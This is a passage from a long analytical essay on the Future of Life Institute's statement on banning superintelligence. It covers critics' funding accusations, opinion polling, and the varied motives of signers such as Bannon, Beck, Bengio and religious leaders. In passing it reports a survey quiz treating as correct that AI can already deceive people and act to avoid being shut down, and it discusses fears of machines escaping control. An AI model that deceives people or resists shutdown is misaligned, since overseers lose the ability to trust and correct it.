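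Sacks attacked Anthropic on 14 October, eight days before the launch, in reply to an essay by Jack Clark, one of its founders, about his fear of what AI was becoming. Sacks wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture means that an industry bends the rules to its own benefit, for instance by supporting requirements that smaller competitors can't afford. Dario Amodei pointed out a week later that the California transparency law, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. That weakens the complaint about start-ups, though large companies can still benefit from rules they helped to write.

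The charge doesn't apply to FLI's statement. A company that wanted protection from competitors would be unlikely to ask the government to prohibit the technology it hopes to build, and the heads of the leading American laboratories did not sign. Bannon had no wish to defend Anthropic. In July he had put both Amodei and Sacks on his list of dangerous men.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks made his most serious accusation in a November post, where he said that Americans' distrust of AI was manufactured (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Fortune). He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations funded by a few billionaires from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. Some of its members prioritise preventing human extinction.

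He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the culture of technology and has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict AI regulation or a moratorium. She traces much of their money to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn; Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the FTX exchange. She says they have spent more than $1 billion, and that Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, is "by far" the largest donor.

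Sacks was right that the money exists and that it comes from a small number of people. In 2021, for example, Buterin gave FLI cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million. Some of the money also reaches journalism, because FLI supports Transformer's publisher. But FLI's early backers included Musk as well as Tallinn, and Musk is an old PayPal colleague of Sacks who is not part of the movement Sacks was attacking.

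The $1 billion is a poor measure of propaganda because Weiss-Blatt's total, which is for efforts to "study or mitigate" extreme risks from AI, includes technical research. Roytburg writes that Open Philanthropy has funded work at OpenAI and Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended. Her article doesn't separate donors' spending on research from their spending on persuading the public, and without that division nobody can say how large the alleged campaign was. Open Philanthropy told her that its work was nonpartisan and that AI had "enormous potential" as well as unprecedented risks.

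The claim that this money changed public opinion has even less support. Sacks cited a survey in which 83% of people in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The gap could have many causes, including how fast living standards have risen in each country and what the press may print. The same two figures appear in an Ipsos survey that Stanford's AI Index published in 2025, in which Canada scored 40% and the Netherlands 36%. If American donors had turned Americans against AI, the United States would probably stand out from similar countries, and it doesn't. The donors also fund some work abroad, so this isn't a perfect test.

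The public may not be repeating the donors' message. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a popular newsletter on effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's worries are about cheating, bias and lost jobs, "not the ones the billionaires talk about". Adelstein was defending his own movement and offered no figures. If he is right, the campaign achieved surprisingly little for $1 billion, although it might still have made people more suspicious of AI in general.

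AI companies also try to shape opinion. Kokotajlo remembers hearing at OpenAI that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI", because people would otherwise be angry and not let it build the technology. This is one former employee's recollection. Sacks wasn't neutral either, since he came to the White House from venture capital. Adelstein argued that if wealthy people agree a risk is serious, that "isn't an argument against it".

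Funding does matter in one respect. FLI wanted to show that many different people had independently reached the same view, but it gathered the first names itself, and a list that a well-funded organisation recruits is weaker evidence of spontaneous agreement than one whose signers found one another. Still, the money is unlikely to explain Bannon's and Beck's views. Beck was discussing machines more intelligent than people in 2012, and Bannon was denouncing transhumanists in February 2021, three months before Buterin's gift.

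Neither Roytburg's article nor Mowshowitz's survey of the criticism records a direct response to Bannon's or Beck's signature by Sacks, Musk or Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist at whose firm Krishnan used to work. Roytburg doesn't mention the statement. The three men post on X so often that one of them may have responded without either writer noticing. Tegmark claimed in his debate with Ball that Sacks also finds the idea of losing control of the Earth to machines "kind of dystopian". If so, Sacks shared the fear behind the statement's first condition but disagreed with the signers about how likely the danger was and what the government should do about it.

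## Did their audiences agree?

There appears to be no published survey of what *War Room* viewers or Beck's listeners think about AI, let alone about banning superintelligence. The best substitute is polling of Republicans, most of whom want companies to develop AI carefully and under rules. But many Republicans listen to neither man, and someone can want rules without wanting a ban.

### The listeners themselves

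Podcast audiences are hard to survey because each is a small part of the population. Miljanich and Lall, in *What Podcaster Audiences Want From U.S. Democracy*, analysed a 2025 study in which Gallup and the Kettering Foundation questioned more than 20,000 American adults. Only about 1,000 named a podcaster or online influencer as one of their top news sources. Too few of those followed Beck for Gallup to report on them separately, so it grouped them with followers of Joe Rogan, Tucker Carlson, Megyn Kelly and Tim Pool as a right-leaning audience. The analysis doesn't mention Bannon or AI. When Pew Research Center asked about 30 news sources, Rogan's was the only podcast with a large enough audience to include, according to Ad Fontes Media's *The Growing Influence of Podcasts as a News Source*.

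Gallup's results are still a reason to be cautious about relying on party polls. In the right-leaning group, 33% agreed that government officials are held accountable to the law, compared with 48% of all Republicans. The group was also less likely to think voting is a very effective way to influence government (41% against 51%). If Beck's listeners are like the rest of the group, they are more cynical about government than the average Republican. That could make them more eager for someone to stop the AI companies, or more suspicious of any agency with the power to do it.

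Calls and online comments would be weak evidence even if somebody had counted them, because the few people who phone a radio show or comment on an article are not typical of its audience. Some listeners might have liked the proposed ban but disliked seeing Susan Rice and Prince Harry among the signatories, and others might have distrusted AI companies and federal regulators equally. There is no good evidence of how common either reaction was.

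Listeners' actions are also hard to trace. The statement had about 65,000 signatures by the end of October, but the published totals don't show how many signers heard about it from Beck or Bannon. The June campaign to protect state laws is still the clearest sign that some of Bannon's viewers would act on AI, but Mike Davis's count of people who contacted their senators doesn't include viewers who did nothing.

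### FLI's poll

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had its own polling ready for the launch. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports an online survey of 2,000 American adults, which the firm Bryson Gillette ran between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the definition in the statement's preamble. They also read that supporters expected enormous benefits, that critics warned of extreme risks, and that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or weeks. The description did not mention that other researchers doubt this.

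Answers on how superhuman AI should be developed split roughly as follows. The first two figures come from Transformer, and the 11% and 4% are calculated by subtraction.

| Position on superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| Ambiguous, in the pollster's classification | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | 11% |
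| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| Remainder, probably unsure | 4% |

FLI added the first two rows to get its figure of 64%. Only the second group clearly holds the statement's position, that the ban should end once certain conditions are met. The first group is closer to Joe Allen, whose religious objection no safety research could answer. If someone confirmed that superhuman AI was safe, as many as two-thirds of adults might accept it. But only 16% were willing to go ahead as things stood, so the statement's second condition, strong public buy-in, was far from met.

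The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes the 64% as wanting "scientific agreement" on safety first, but the pollster's description of that answer doesn't mention scientists. The difference may matter on the right, because a conservative could belong to the 64% and still object to letting scientists decide when the ban should end. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that the parties differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, although AI itself was not a polarised issue. In FLI's poll, 29% of conservatives and 31% of Republican women trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, compared with about 20% of all adults.

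The pollster called the 64% "ideologically comparable to adults overall", so opposition was not concentrated on the left. Of the 16% who accepted development, 47% were Republicans. If Republicans made up about two-fifths of the sample, nearly one in five of them accepted development, compared with about one in seven other respondents. Two-thirds of Republicans expected companies to develop superhuman AI eventually, and 22% thought that something would prevent it. Beck repeatedly asked Tegmark whether anyone could stop it, and many of his listeners probably had the same question.

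FLI's 73% for robust regulation comes from a different question, which let people support several approaches at once. Slow, heavily regulated development got 73%, and about as many people wanted AI regulated like medicines. An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe got 64%, which is easy to confuse with the other 64%. Regulation "like software" also did well and was Republicans' second choice. Most software, unlike medicines, needs no approval before sale, so people who supported both approaches were probably endorsing rules in general.

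FLI also reported that people who knew more about AI were more cautious. Among those who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers, who leaned Republican. But the quiz's correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who already feared AI would tend to get those questions right, so the scoring partly explains the link between knowledge and caution.

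### From 5% to 95%

In the press release, which Hardin wrote, Tegmark said, "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." That figure is everyone except the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible", so it includes people who were unsure, those whose answers the pollster found ambiguous, and the 11% who would let companies develop superhuman AI in the normal way. Some of the 95% might also be happy with fast progress under sensible rules.

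The 95% claim is defensible if "don't want a race" means only that people did not pick the fastest option. But most listeners would take it to mean that 95% opposed what the companies were doing, and in the poll that group was 64%. Blaze Media's *MIT professor's 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity* (2025) repeated Tegmark's line that "less than 5%" want the race, without saying how everyone else had answered.

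FLI's description of the 5% is also doubtful. FLI called them the only supporters of the "status quo of fast, unregulated development", but the American status quo in October 2025 was companies developing AI through normal business processes, which was a separate answer in the poll. The pollster described the full 16%, about three times as many people, as "bought into continued development under current conditions".

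Another part of the same survey suggests that even more people would tolerate a lack of rules if asked directly. Among the lowest scorers on the quiz, 39% supported "unrestricted development" of advanced AI. This group made up 15% of the sample, so its supporters alone amount to nearly 6% of adults. Support was also 39% among people who used AI every day, and 52% among those who worked in AI.

Tegmark exaggerated the poll's result, though it was still strong. Nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions, about one in six accepted it, and the rest were in between or didn't know.

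### Speed, rules and China

Most independent pollsters have asked milder questions, about how fast AI should develop and whether the government should regulate it. Republicans still favor caution. Gallup, working with a think tank that promotes American technological competitiveness, found that 80% of adults and 79% of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. 9% of adults preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules.

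Researchers at the University of Maryland tested such views in July 2025 by presenting respondents with the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Respondents found it fairly persuasive, but majorities of both parties still favoured all five domestic proposals, according to CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Three of the proposals covered AI that makes important decisions about people, such as in healthcare or banking, and two covered deepfakes. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* adds that most Republicans also wanted the United States to seek a treaty banning the development of weapons that fire autonomously. This result is the closest to the statement, because it shows Republicans accepting an international ban on developing one kind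 of AI. A weapons ban is much easier to support, though, because it wouldn't require anyone to give up benefits such as a cure for cancer.

Republican voters seem to have agreed with Bannon on preemption. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that wanted the ban on state AI laws removed from Trump's bill, commissioned a poll from Echelon Insights. In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, Echelon's co-founder Kristen Soltis Anderson said that voters did not want the federal government telling states what they could do about AI. Common Sense Media had an obvious interest in this result, but the Senate's 99–1 vote suggests that politicians read public opinion similarly.

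Mentioning China makes more people favour speed. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll from that December, which asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. About 80% chose care. Republicans, conservatives and voters over 65 were more likely than others to choose speed, although most of them chose care too. The result for older voters is relevant because talk radio has an older audience, and because older people were more opposed to superhuman AI in FLI's poll. They may worry about both superintelligence and China, and answer according to which one the pollster mentions.

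A poll by America's New Majority Project, from 2024 or earlier, measured the effect within a single survey. After people considered the threat of China leading the world in AI, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, but still only to 33%. In the same poll, 82% of Republicans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. On this point, Republican voters are much closer to Bannon, who wanted to cut off China's chips, than to Tegmark, who thought trust wasn't necessary.

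Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) described a similar choice in the Axios Harris poll that spring, without mentioning China. Together the polls show how much the share in favour of speed depends on the alternatives on offer:

| Poll | Answer in favour of speed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Develop superhuman AI as quickly as possible | 5% |
| Gallup | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules on safety and data security | 9% |
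| Balara, for Fox News | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | about 20% |
| Axios | Develop AI quickly, even with mistakes along the way | 23% |
| America's New Majority Project | Develop AI as quickly as possible, after considering China | 33% |

FLI's 5% is the lowest figure, partly because its respondents could choose from several other answers and were asked about the most alarming kind of AI. The highest figure is a third, so a majority favors caution in every row.

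People who want caution don't agree on who should enforce it. In the Fox poll, 28% of voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation. In Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 44% of adults trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47% had little or no trust in it. Beck asked his listeners to sign a single sentence, which they could do without choosing who would enforce the prohibition.

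### Which danger worries voters most?

FLI's survey doesn't really show whether their audiences agreed. FLI asked whether each of several risks was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and between 61% and 66% of respondents said yes to each. AI becoming impossible to control and human extinction each got 66%, and the concentration of power in whoever creates the technology got 65%. For expert-level AI, mass unemployment got 61%. Respondents seem to have agreed with nearly every risk they were shown. They also tended to accept the benefits, and 59% thought competition with other countries was a good reason to build superhuman AI.

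Other polls show larger gaps. In March 2025 YouGov found that 74% of adults were concerned about AI concentrating power in technology companies, and 37% were concerned that it could end the human race. The Future of Life Institute itself cites these figures. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In the Echelon poll, 95% of Republicans were concerned about what AI might expose children to.

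These questions are too different for an exact ranking. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes an April 2025 poll in which 56% worried that AI would threaten humanity's future. That is far above YouGov's 37% a month earlier, presumably because a threat to humanity's future covers more than extinction. Neither figure measures loss of control as researchers define it. But far more people worry about power, jobs and children than about extinction, so Bannon's usual complaints about oligarchs and lost work probably appeal to more people than Beck's warning about the end of humanity.

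There is less evidence on prices. The writer for Blaze Media's quarterly counted electricity among the material issues but put superintelligence in the "spiritual" half of the fight, alongside the question of whether people are creating a god. A reader who worries about her electricity bill could oppose a new data centre without caring whether superintelligence is ever built. She would side with Bannon in most arguments about AI companies but would not strongly support the statement.

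### Did the hosts lead opinion or follow it?

Most Americans were already worried when the two men signed. In May 2023, 61% told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Slashdot's *AI Threatens Humanity's Future, 61% of Americans Say*. The same year, YouGov asked Americans for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, whether regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports that 63% agreed, 16% disagreed and 21% didn't know. FLI's 64% two years later is almost the same as the 63% who agreed, although the questions differ. FLI finished its interviews 17 days before the launch, so the signatures can't have affected its results.

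Bannon was fairly late with his warnings about jobs. The day before his May broadcast on unemployment, Axios reported that 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right. Beck has a better claim to being early. *Glenn Beck discusses the Singularity, cites SI researchers* reproduces part of his book *Cowards*, whose final chapter is about "the coming intelligence explosion". He cited researchers from the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He may well have introduced many conservatives to the idea a decade before most pollsters asked about it.

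Even so, the two men can't have produced the national majority. Gallup's figures imply that only about 5% of adults count any podcaster or influencer among their top news sources. Beck is also on the radio, and many people hear a show without relying on it for news, but his and Bannon's combined audience would still be far too small to account for 60% of the country. The Fox poll is further evidence of this. The share of voters extremely or very worried about AI rose seven points in two years, to 63%, and the groups with notable increases included liberals, Democrats, independents and voters under 30. Balara doesn't list Republicans or conservatives among those groups, though she describes the increase as widespread.

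Concern has probably continued to grow. *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly* (Çelebi, 2026) also reports that 51% said AI was advancing faster than they had expected. That poll came out seven months after the statement, and AI had changed so much by then that nobody could separate the hosts' influence from the effect of the news.

The hosts could still have led their own audiences. To test this, a pollster could show the statement's sentence to three randomly chosen groups of Republicans. One group would read that Bannon and Beck had signed, another that Rice and Prince Harry had, and the third would see no names. With about 1,500 people in each group, the pollster would have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference in support. Finding enough regular listeners would be harder, since even Gallup's 20,000 interviews included too few of Beck's listeners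 to report on them. FLI could also compare when people signed with when Beck read out the web address.

FLI said the statement was meant to create common knowledge, which none of this would measure. To measure it, a pollster would have to ask Republicans how many other Republicans they think want a ban. If listeners' guesses were far too low before the broadcasts and more accurate afterwards, Bannon and Beck would have done what the preamble intended, even if no listener's own opinion had changed.

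## How much did the signers have in common?

The signers agreed that people should build AI tools but not systems that nobody can direct. They agreed much less about what people stood to lose, who was to blame and whether the prohibition should ever end. They also didn't divide neatly into left and right. When they talked about control, the evangelical leaders sounded like the AI scientists, and a Hollywood actor sounded much like Steve Bannon.

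### What they said at the launch

The press release that Hardin wrote for FLI quotes eleven signers besides FLI's own leaders. Neither Bannon nor Beck is among them, so their reasons have to be found in their own speeches and broadcasts.

Yoshua Bengio wanted scientists to work out how to design AI systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers didn't intend, or malicious use, where somebody tells it to do harm. But he described this as necessary "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he seems to regard the prohibition as a stage on the way there. Stuart Russell asked for "adequate safety measures", which also implies that a system might one day meet that standard.

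Johnnie Moore, the evangelical leader, called superintelligent machines "not only unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary". If he thinks building them is wrong in itself, no scientific consensus would change his mind. Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals made a milder objection, to a race "without clear and morally informed parameters", and might accept a slower effort that had them. The actor Stephen Fry went furthest, saying superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. On that view, the statement's first condition can never be met, and Beck's claim that superintelligence "cannot be controlled" has the same implication.

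Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, spoke about human rights, inequality and the planet, and asked for "human-centred AI that serves dignity and justice". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt asked whether AI needed to "groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and make fortunes from advertising. He said that this was what big technology companies meant by superintelligence. The statement uses the word differently, and a chatbot that did all of those things would remain legal under the ban. Gordon-Levitt has presumably heard the arguments about extinction, because his wife, Tasha McCauley, sat on the OpenAI board that briefly removed Sam Altman in 2023, but he chose to raise other concerns.

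Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official, doesn't fit any of the four groups below. He sounded more like a preacher than Kim did, warning of "human hubris" and "power without moral restraint".

| Group | What people might lose | Who is to blame | What should replace the race | Who should enforce a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populist-right broadcasters (Bannon, Beck) | Jobs, self-government and human nature (Bannon); mastery over machines (Beck) | A few technology owners | Companies under strict laws (Bannon); AI as a tool (Beck) | American lawmakers (Bannon); not stated (Beck) |
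| AI scientists (Bengio, Russell) | Human lives, and the public's say over its future | Developers who continue despite admitting the danger (Russell) | Research into safe design (Bengio); required safety measures (Russell) | Not stated |
| Religious leaders (Moore, Kim) | Safety and moral limits (Moore); AI's potential to relieve suffering (Kim) | Nobody in particular | Tools that solve practical problems | Not stated |
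| Progressives and entertainers (Robinson, Gordon-Levitt) | Dignity and common humanity (Robinson); children's safety (Gordon-Levitt) | Large technology companies (Gordon-Levitt) | Human-centred AI (Robinson); specific tools (Gordon-Levitt) | Not stated |

The last column is nearly empty because comments for a press release are short, and few people would use one to propose a system of inspection. The column about blame matters because whom a signer blames affects what kind of enforcement they would accept. Max Tegmark told the Associated Press that he empathised with the heads of the AI companies, who were "so stuck in this race to the bottom" that they felt unable to stop. On that view, replacing Altman with a kinder man would change little, and Altman might welcome a rule that bound every company. Bannon thinks the men themselves are the problem. A licensing system that made AI safe and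 left the same executives in charge could satisfy Tegmark, but it would give Bannon very little of what he wants.

### Three meanings of "control"

Several signers used the word "control", or complained about lacking it, and they did not all mean the same thing.

Some meant people's control over machines, the only one of the three meanings that AI researchers call loss of control. Moore spoke of machines "that nobody knows how to control", and Kim of "machines and mechanisms we cannot control". Jon Wolfsthal, who served on Barack Obama's National Security Council, said that a technology smarter than humanity must not be "unleashed" until its developers know it can't escape. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, wrote that neither America nor China "wins" by building something it demonstrably can't control. Beck, too, warned on launch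 day about losing control of "our technology".

Others meant the public's control over companies. Gordon-Levitt seems to be among them, since the AI he complains about does exactly what its owners want. Bengio also said the public needed "a much stronger say" in decisions about the future. Anthony Aguirre of FLI complained that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity "if this is OK".

Bannon was also concerned about a nation's control over its own future. In September 2025 he gave the closing remarks at the National Conservatism Conference (NatCon), a gathering of the nationalist right. *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reproduces part of his speech. He granted that AI might have "tremendous upsides" but compared it to a "bottomless pit". He doubted that the people building it were dedicated to the United States, because some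 of them talk about belonging to a network rather than a country. "I don't want them making decisions for the American people," he said.

That is a complaint about both companies and foreign loyalties. Only the remark about the pit, with a downside that "nobody understands", comes near what worries Bengio, and Bannon didn't say what the downside was. His language elsewhere is just as sweeping and vague. He told Blaze Media's quarterly that AI was "the central issue of our time" and the most important thing happening in the history of *Homo sapiens*. Someone who feared a machine escaping human control might say this, but so might someone who feared, as Bannon does, that enhanced humans will leave everyone else behind.

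People could have one of the three kinds of control without the others. If the Chinese government built a superintelligence that obeyed every order, people would control the machine, but Americans would have lost control of their future. If an American company built one with the approval of Congress and most voters, and the machine then escaped, the public would have lost control of the machine despite having controlled the company. Control over the machine is in one respect the most basic of the three, because people who lost it could no longer count on companies or governments to recover the others. But the threat to it is also the hardest to demonstrate in advance, whereas anyone can already see that a few companies are very powerful.

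### Tools instead of a race

The signers did share a preference for AI tools over superintelligence. Moore wanted "powerful AI tools that help cure diseases", Gordon-Levitt wanted "specific AI tools that can help cure diseases", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari wanted "controllable AI tools to help real people today". Moore and Harari both called superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and Fry saw "simply no need" for it.

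An evangelical adviser to Donald Trump and a secular Israeli historian are unlikely to have chosen the same two words independently. FLI gathered these comments, and its preamble also begins with the benefits of tools, so some of the wording may well have come from there. The agreement could still be sincere, because people often endorse a phrase that someone else thought of.

Calling superintelligence "unnecessary" also makes a factual claim, and a doubtful one. Nobody knows whether specialised tools would cure diseases as quickly as a safe superintelligence could. If they would take decades longer, the prohibition would lead to deaths, and a signer who says superintelligence is unnecessary has avoided weighing those deaths. Bengio was more careful, saying that advances in AI could "unlock solutions to major global challenges" and that they carried significant risks.

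### Agreeing without agreeing why

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, called this kind of bargain an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept a conclusion without agreeing on the deeper theory behind it. His simplest example is the protection of endangered species. Some people think humans have duties to nature, others want stable ecosystems, and others hope an obscure plant will yield a medicine. They can all support the same law.

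Sunstein also described the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for American federal courts. Its seven members could not agree on how to rank crimes by what the offender deserved, and they had no evidence detailed enough to set each sentence by how much crime it would deter. They gave up on a theory and started mainly from the average of past sentences.

He thought this let people with opposed beliefs get something done without attacking what matters most to each other, and that those who lose an argument "lose a decision, but not the world". *Bridging the gap* (Maas and Stix, 2021) had already proposed the idea for AI policy, as a way for researchers who worry about present harms to work with those who worry about more distant ones. FLI applied it to a much broader group. Bannon could sign without conceding anything to Susan Rice on foreign policy, and Moore didn't have to follow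 Bengio's technical reasoning.

But Sunstein was mainly interested in cases where people agree on a particular outcome without settling the theory behind it. People who disagree about why society punishes can still accept that a 60 mph limit applies to a particular driver, because the number leaves no room for interpretation. FLI's sentence contains nothing that precise. It is closer to another case Sunstein discussed, in which people share a principle but disagree about both the theory beneath it and the situations it covers. For instance, most Americans agree that the government may not discriminate by race, but they still argue about affirmative action.

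He noticed that legislators often create regulatory agencies in this way. They agree that rules should be "feasible" or leave "a margin of safety", and people who were not part of the bargain then have to decide what those words require. "Broad scientific consensus" and "strong public buy-in" are vague in the same way, but Congress can rely on an agency and the courts to interpret its terms, and FLI had no body with that authority.

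The signers could easily disagree about a superintelligence that met both of FLI's conditions. Suppose the company that would own it expects to replace most office workers. Russell would probably let the company go ahead. Bannon surely wouldn't, Moore might still think it immoral, and Gordon-Levitt's answer would depend partly on whether it carried advertising.

Amba Kak saw the same difficulty in the summer of 2025, after the Senate removed the ban on state AI laws from Trump's bill. She helps run the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," she said in the institute's *Why the AI moratorium’s defeat may signal a new political era*. She thought it was harder to say what they did want. The Future of Life Institute has since tried to do that with the 33 principles in its *Statement of shared principles on AI*.

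Some weeks before the launch, the policy writer Anton Leicht observed in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that the campaign to leave the European Union had united people with very different motives behind a single demand, and that nobody could easily have moved them on to another issue. He thought the AI safety movement had no goal that ambitious. FLI's prohibition arguably gave it one. The British case is not very encouraging, though, because politicians spent more than three years after the referendum fighting over what leaving meant, and "leave" was a much clearer instruction than "broad scientific consensus".

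Signatures from scientists, pastors and actors are also weaker evidence of danger from an uncontrollable machine than their variety suggests. Someone who signs because they dislike advertising aimed at children, or distrust billionaires, adds no evidence about whether a superintelligence would escape.

### The case for working with Bannon

People who work on AI safety, meaning the prevention of accidents and catastrophes from AI, were arguing about allies like Bannon before FLI published his name. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, spoke at NatCon and then defended himself on LessWrong. He had called AI developers "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". He argued that national conservatives had influence in Washington and could use it against David Sacks and Marc Andreessen, who in his view showed "total contempt for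 AI safety". He thought anyone who cared more about safety than about party politics should learn what national conservatives believed and look for common ground.

Another participant compared such a partnership to America's alliance with the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two countries became adversaries soon after the war ended.

The signers' breadth may also stop either party from taking over the issue. A Republican can't easily dismiss the statement as a Democratic project when Bannon and Beck have signed it, and Rice's signature makes it similarly hard for a Democrat to dismiss it as a Republican one. Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, said in 2026 that no other issue had Bannon, Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders "fighting for the same thing", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. That overstates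 their agreement, since Sanders and Bannon would probably disagree on most of the details.

Leicht's *The Devil You Know* gives a reason to think Bannon offers safety advocates some protection. The Republican Party has no effective altruists and no "AI safety senators", so Sacks can blame safety advocates without political consequences. Using the same language about more openly anti-technology conservatives would start a fight inside his own party. Consistent with this account, Sacks aimed his attack on the "Doomer Industrial Complex" at rich donors and not at Bannon. But Leicht was not recommending the alliance, and he counted "hasty political alignments" among the safety movement's mistakes.

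Populists such as Bannon are also independent of the AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risked being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt those companies.

Some people on the left made their own case for allying with the right. Randi Weingarten, who leads a large teachers' union, said a bigger coalition was what mattered about a later FLI declaration. She reasoned that lawmakers can withstand one union but would be nervous if religious groups and conservatives joined it (Nguyen, 2026, *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*). Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, thinks that progressives could learn from Bannon as well as work with him. She complains that their work on AI "lacks soul" because it deals with economic structures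 and neglects what it means to be human. The most compelling argument for regulation that she had heard came from a 2025 interview with Bannon.

A broad coalition might even make violence less likely. After the 2026 attack on Altman's home, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggested that this kind of trouble was foreseeable, because technical experts had raised the alarm before anyone had built a movement that could turn fear into political action. The idea is plausible, but one alleged attacker is weak evidence for it.

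### The case against

The most obvious objection is moral. Bannon spent four months in prison in 2024 for defying a subpoena from the House committee investigating the attack on the Capitol. FLI then listed him a few places below a Nobel laureate, which could lend him some of the scientists' respectability. A LessWrong user called dr_s came close to this objection when he told Miller that the issue was "complicity" in the administration's illegal acts, and not just a wish to look virtuous. But he was writing about Trump's movement as a whole, and he was willing to set the point aside if human survival was at stake.

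FLI's list probably didn't raise Bannon's standing by much. He already had a large audience, and the interview that impressed Bracy, with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, took place months before the statement. The alliance would be harder to defend morally if allies began to support each other's bills. Spitfire News criticised a later campaign group, Humans First, for praising Senator Marsha Blackburn's plans for AI. Blackburn co-sponsored a bill on children's safety online and, the article argues, strongly hinted that its true purpose was to keep information about LGBTQ people from them. Ordinary rules for chatbots could serve a second purpose like that more easily than a ban on superintelligence could.

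Around the time of the launch, Dean Ball warned of a different danger in a discussion of several AI bills: negative polarization, in which people turn against an idea because of who supports it. Mowshowitz called the warning "an important public service" but would not accept it as a reason for silence. He said that some opponents of AI safety were trying to create the polarization themselves, while claiming that anyone who says superintelligence will probably kill everybody has forced them to politicise the subject. He summed up this style of argument as "look what you made me do". He didn't think safety advocates should limit themselves to small improvements just because such people had power.

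Both men are persuasive, partly because Ball was warning about how to argue, while Mowshowitz was defending the right to say what one believes. Ball was not talking about Bannon, but his point can be applied to him. Bannon's name may repel some liberals, though it may also reassure some conservatives. The greater risk is probably inside the Republican Party, where an official on the tech right might come to see AI safety as Bannon's cause and oppose it for that reason.

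Others think polarization has set in anyway. *The current AI strategic landscape*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that "we're in a lot of trouble" if AI becomes a left-right fight, and says this is almost inevitably happening. Its author suggests ways to interest right-wingers but has "zero interest in pretending" to be one. Merve Hickok, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, blames polarization on the money behind the opposing camps. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that policymakers now either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, resist it, and that civil rights get too little attention as a result.

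Leicht worried about authenticity. He thought the campaign against the ban on state laws had worked because senators believed the anger was genuine, and he named Bannon as one of the people who had channelled it. If safety groups had been organising the populist right beforehand, supporters of the ban could have called the campaign astroturf, meaning a paid campaign made to look spontaneous. By this reasoning, Bannon was most useful to FLI while he had no visible connection with it, so putting his name on an FLI list made him less useful. Within a month, Sacks made a similar accusation of astroturfing about public opinion.

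The objection most relevant to loss of control is that the new allies may not believe in that risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that they "don't necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears". Outside politics, the popular science presenter Hank Green made a paid video with ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and said he takes all the views seriously but leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

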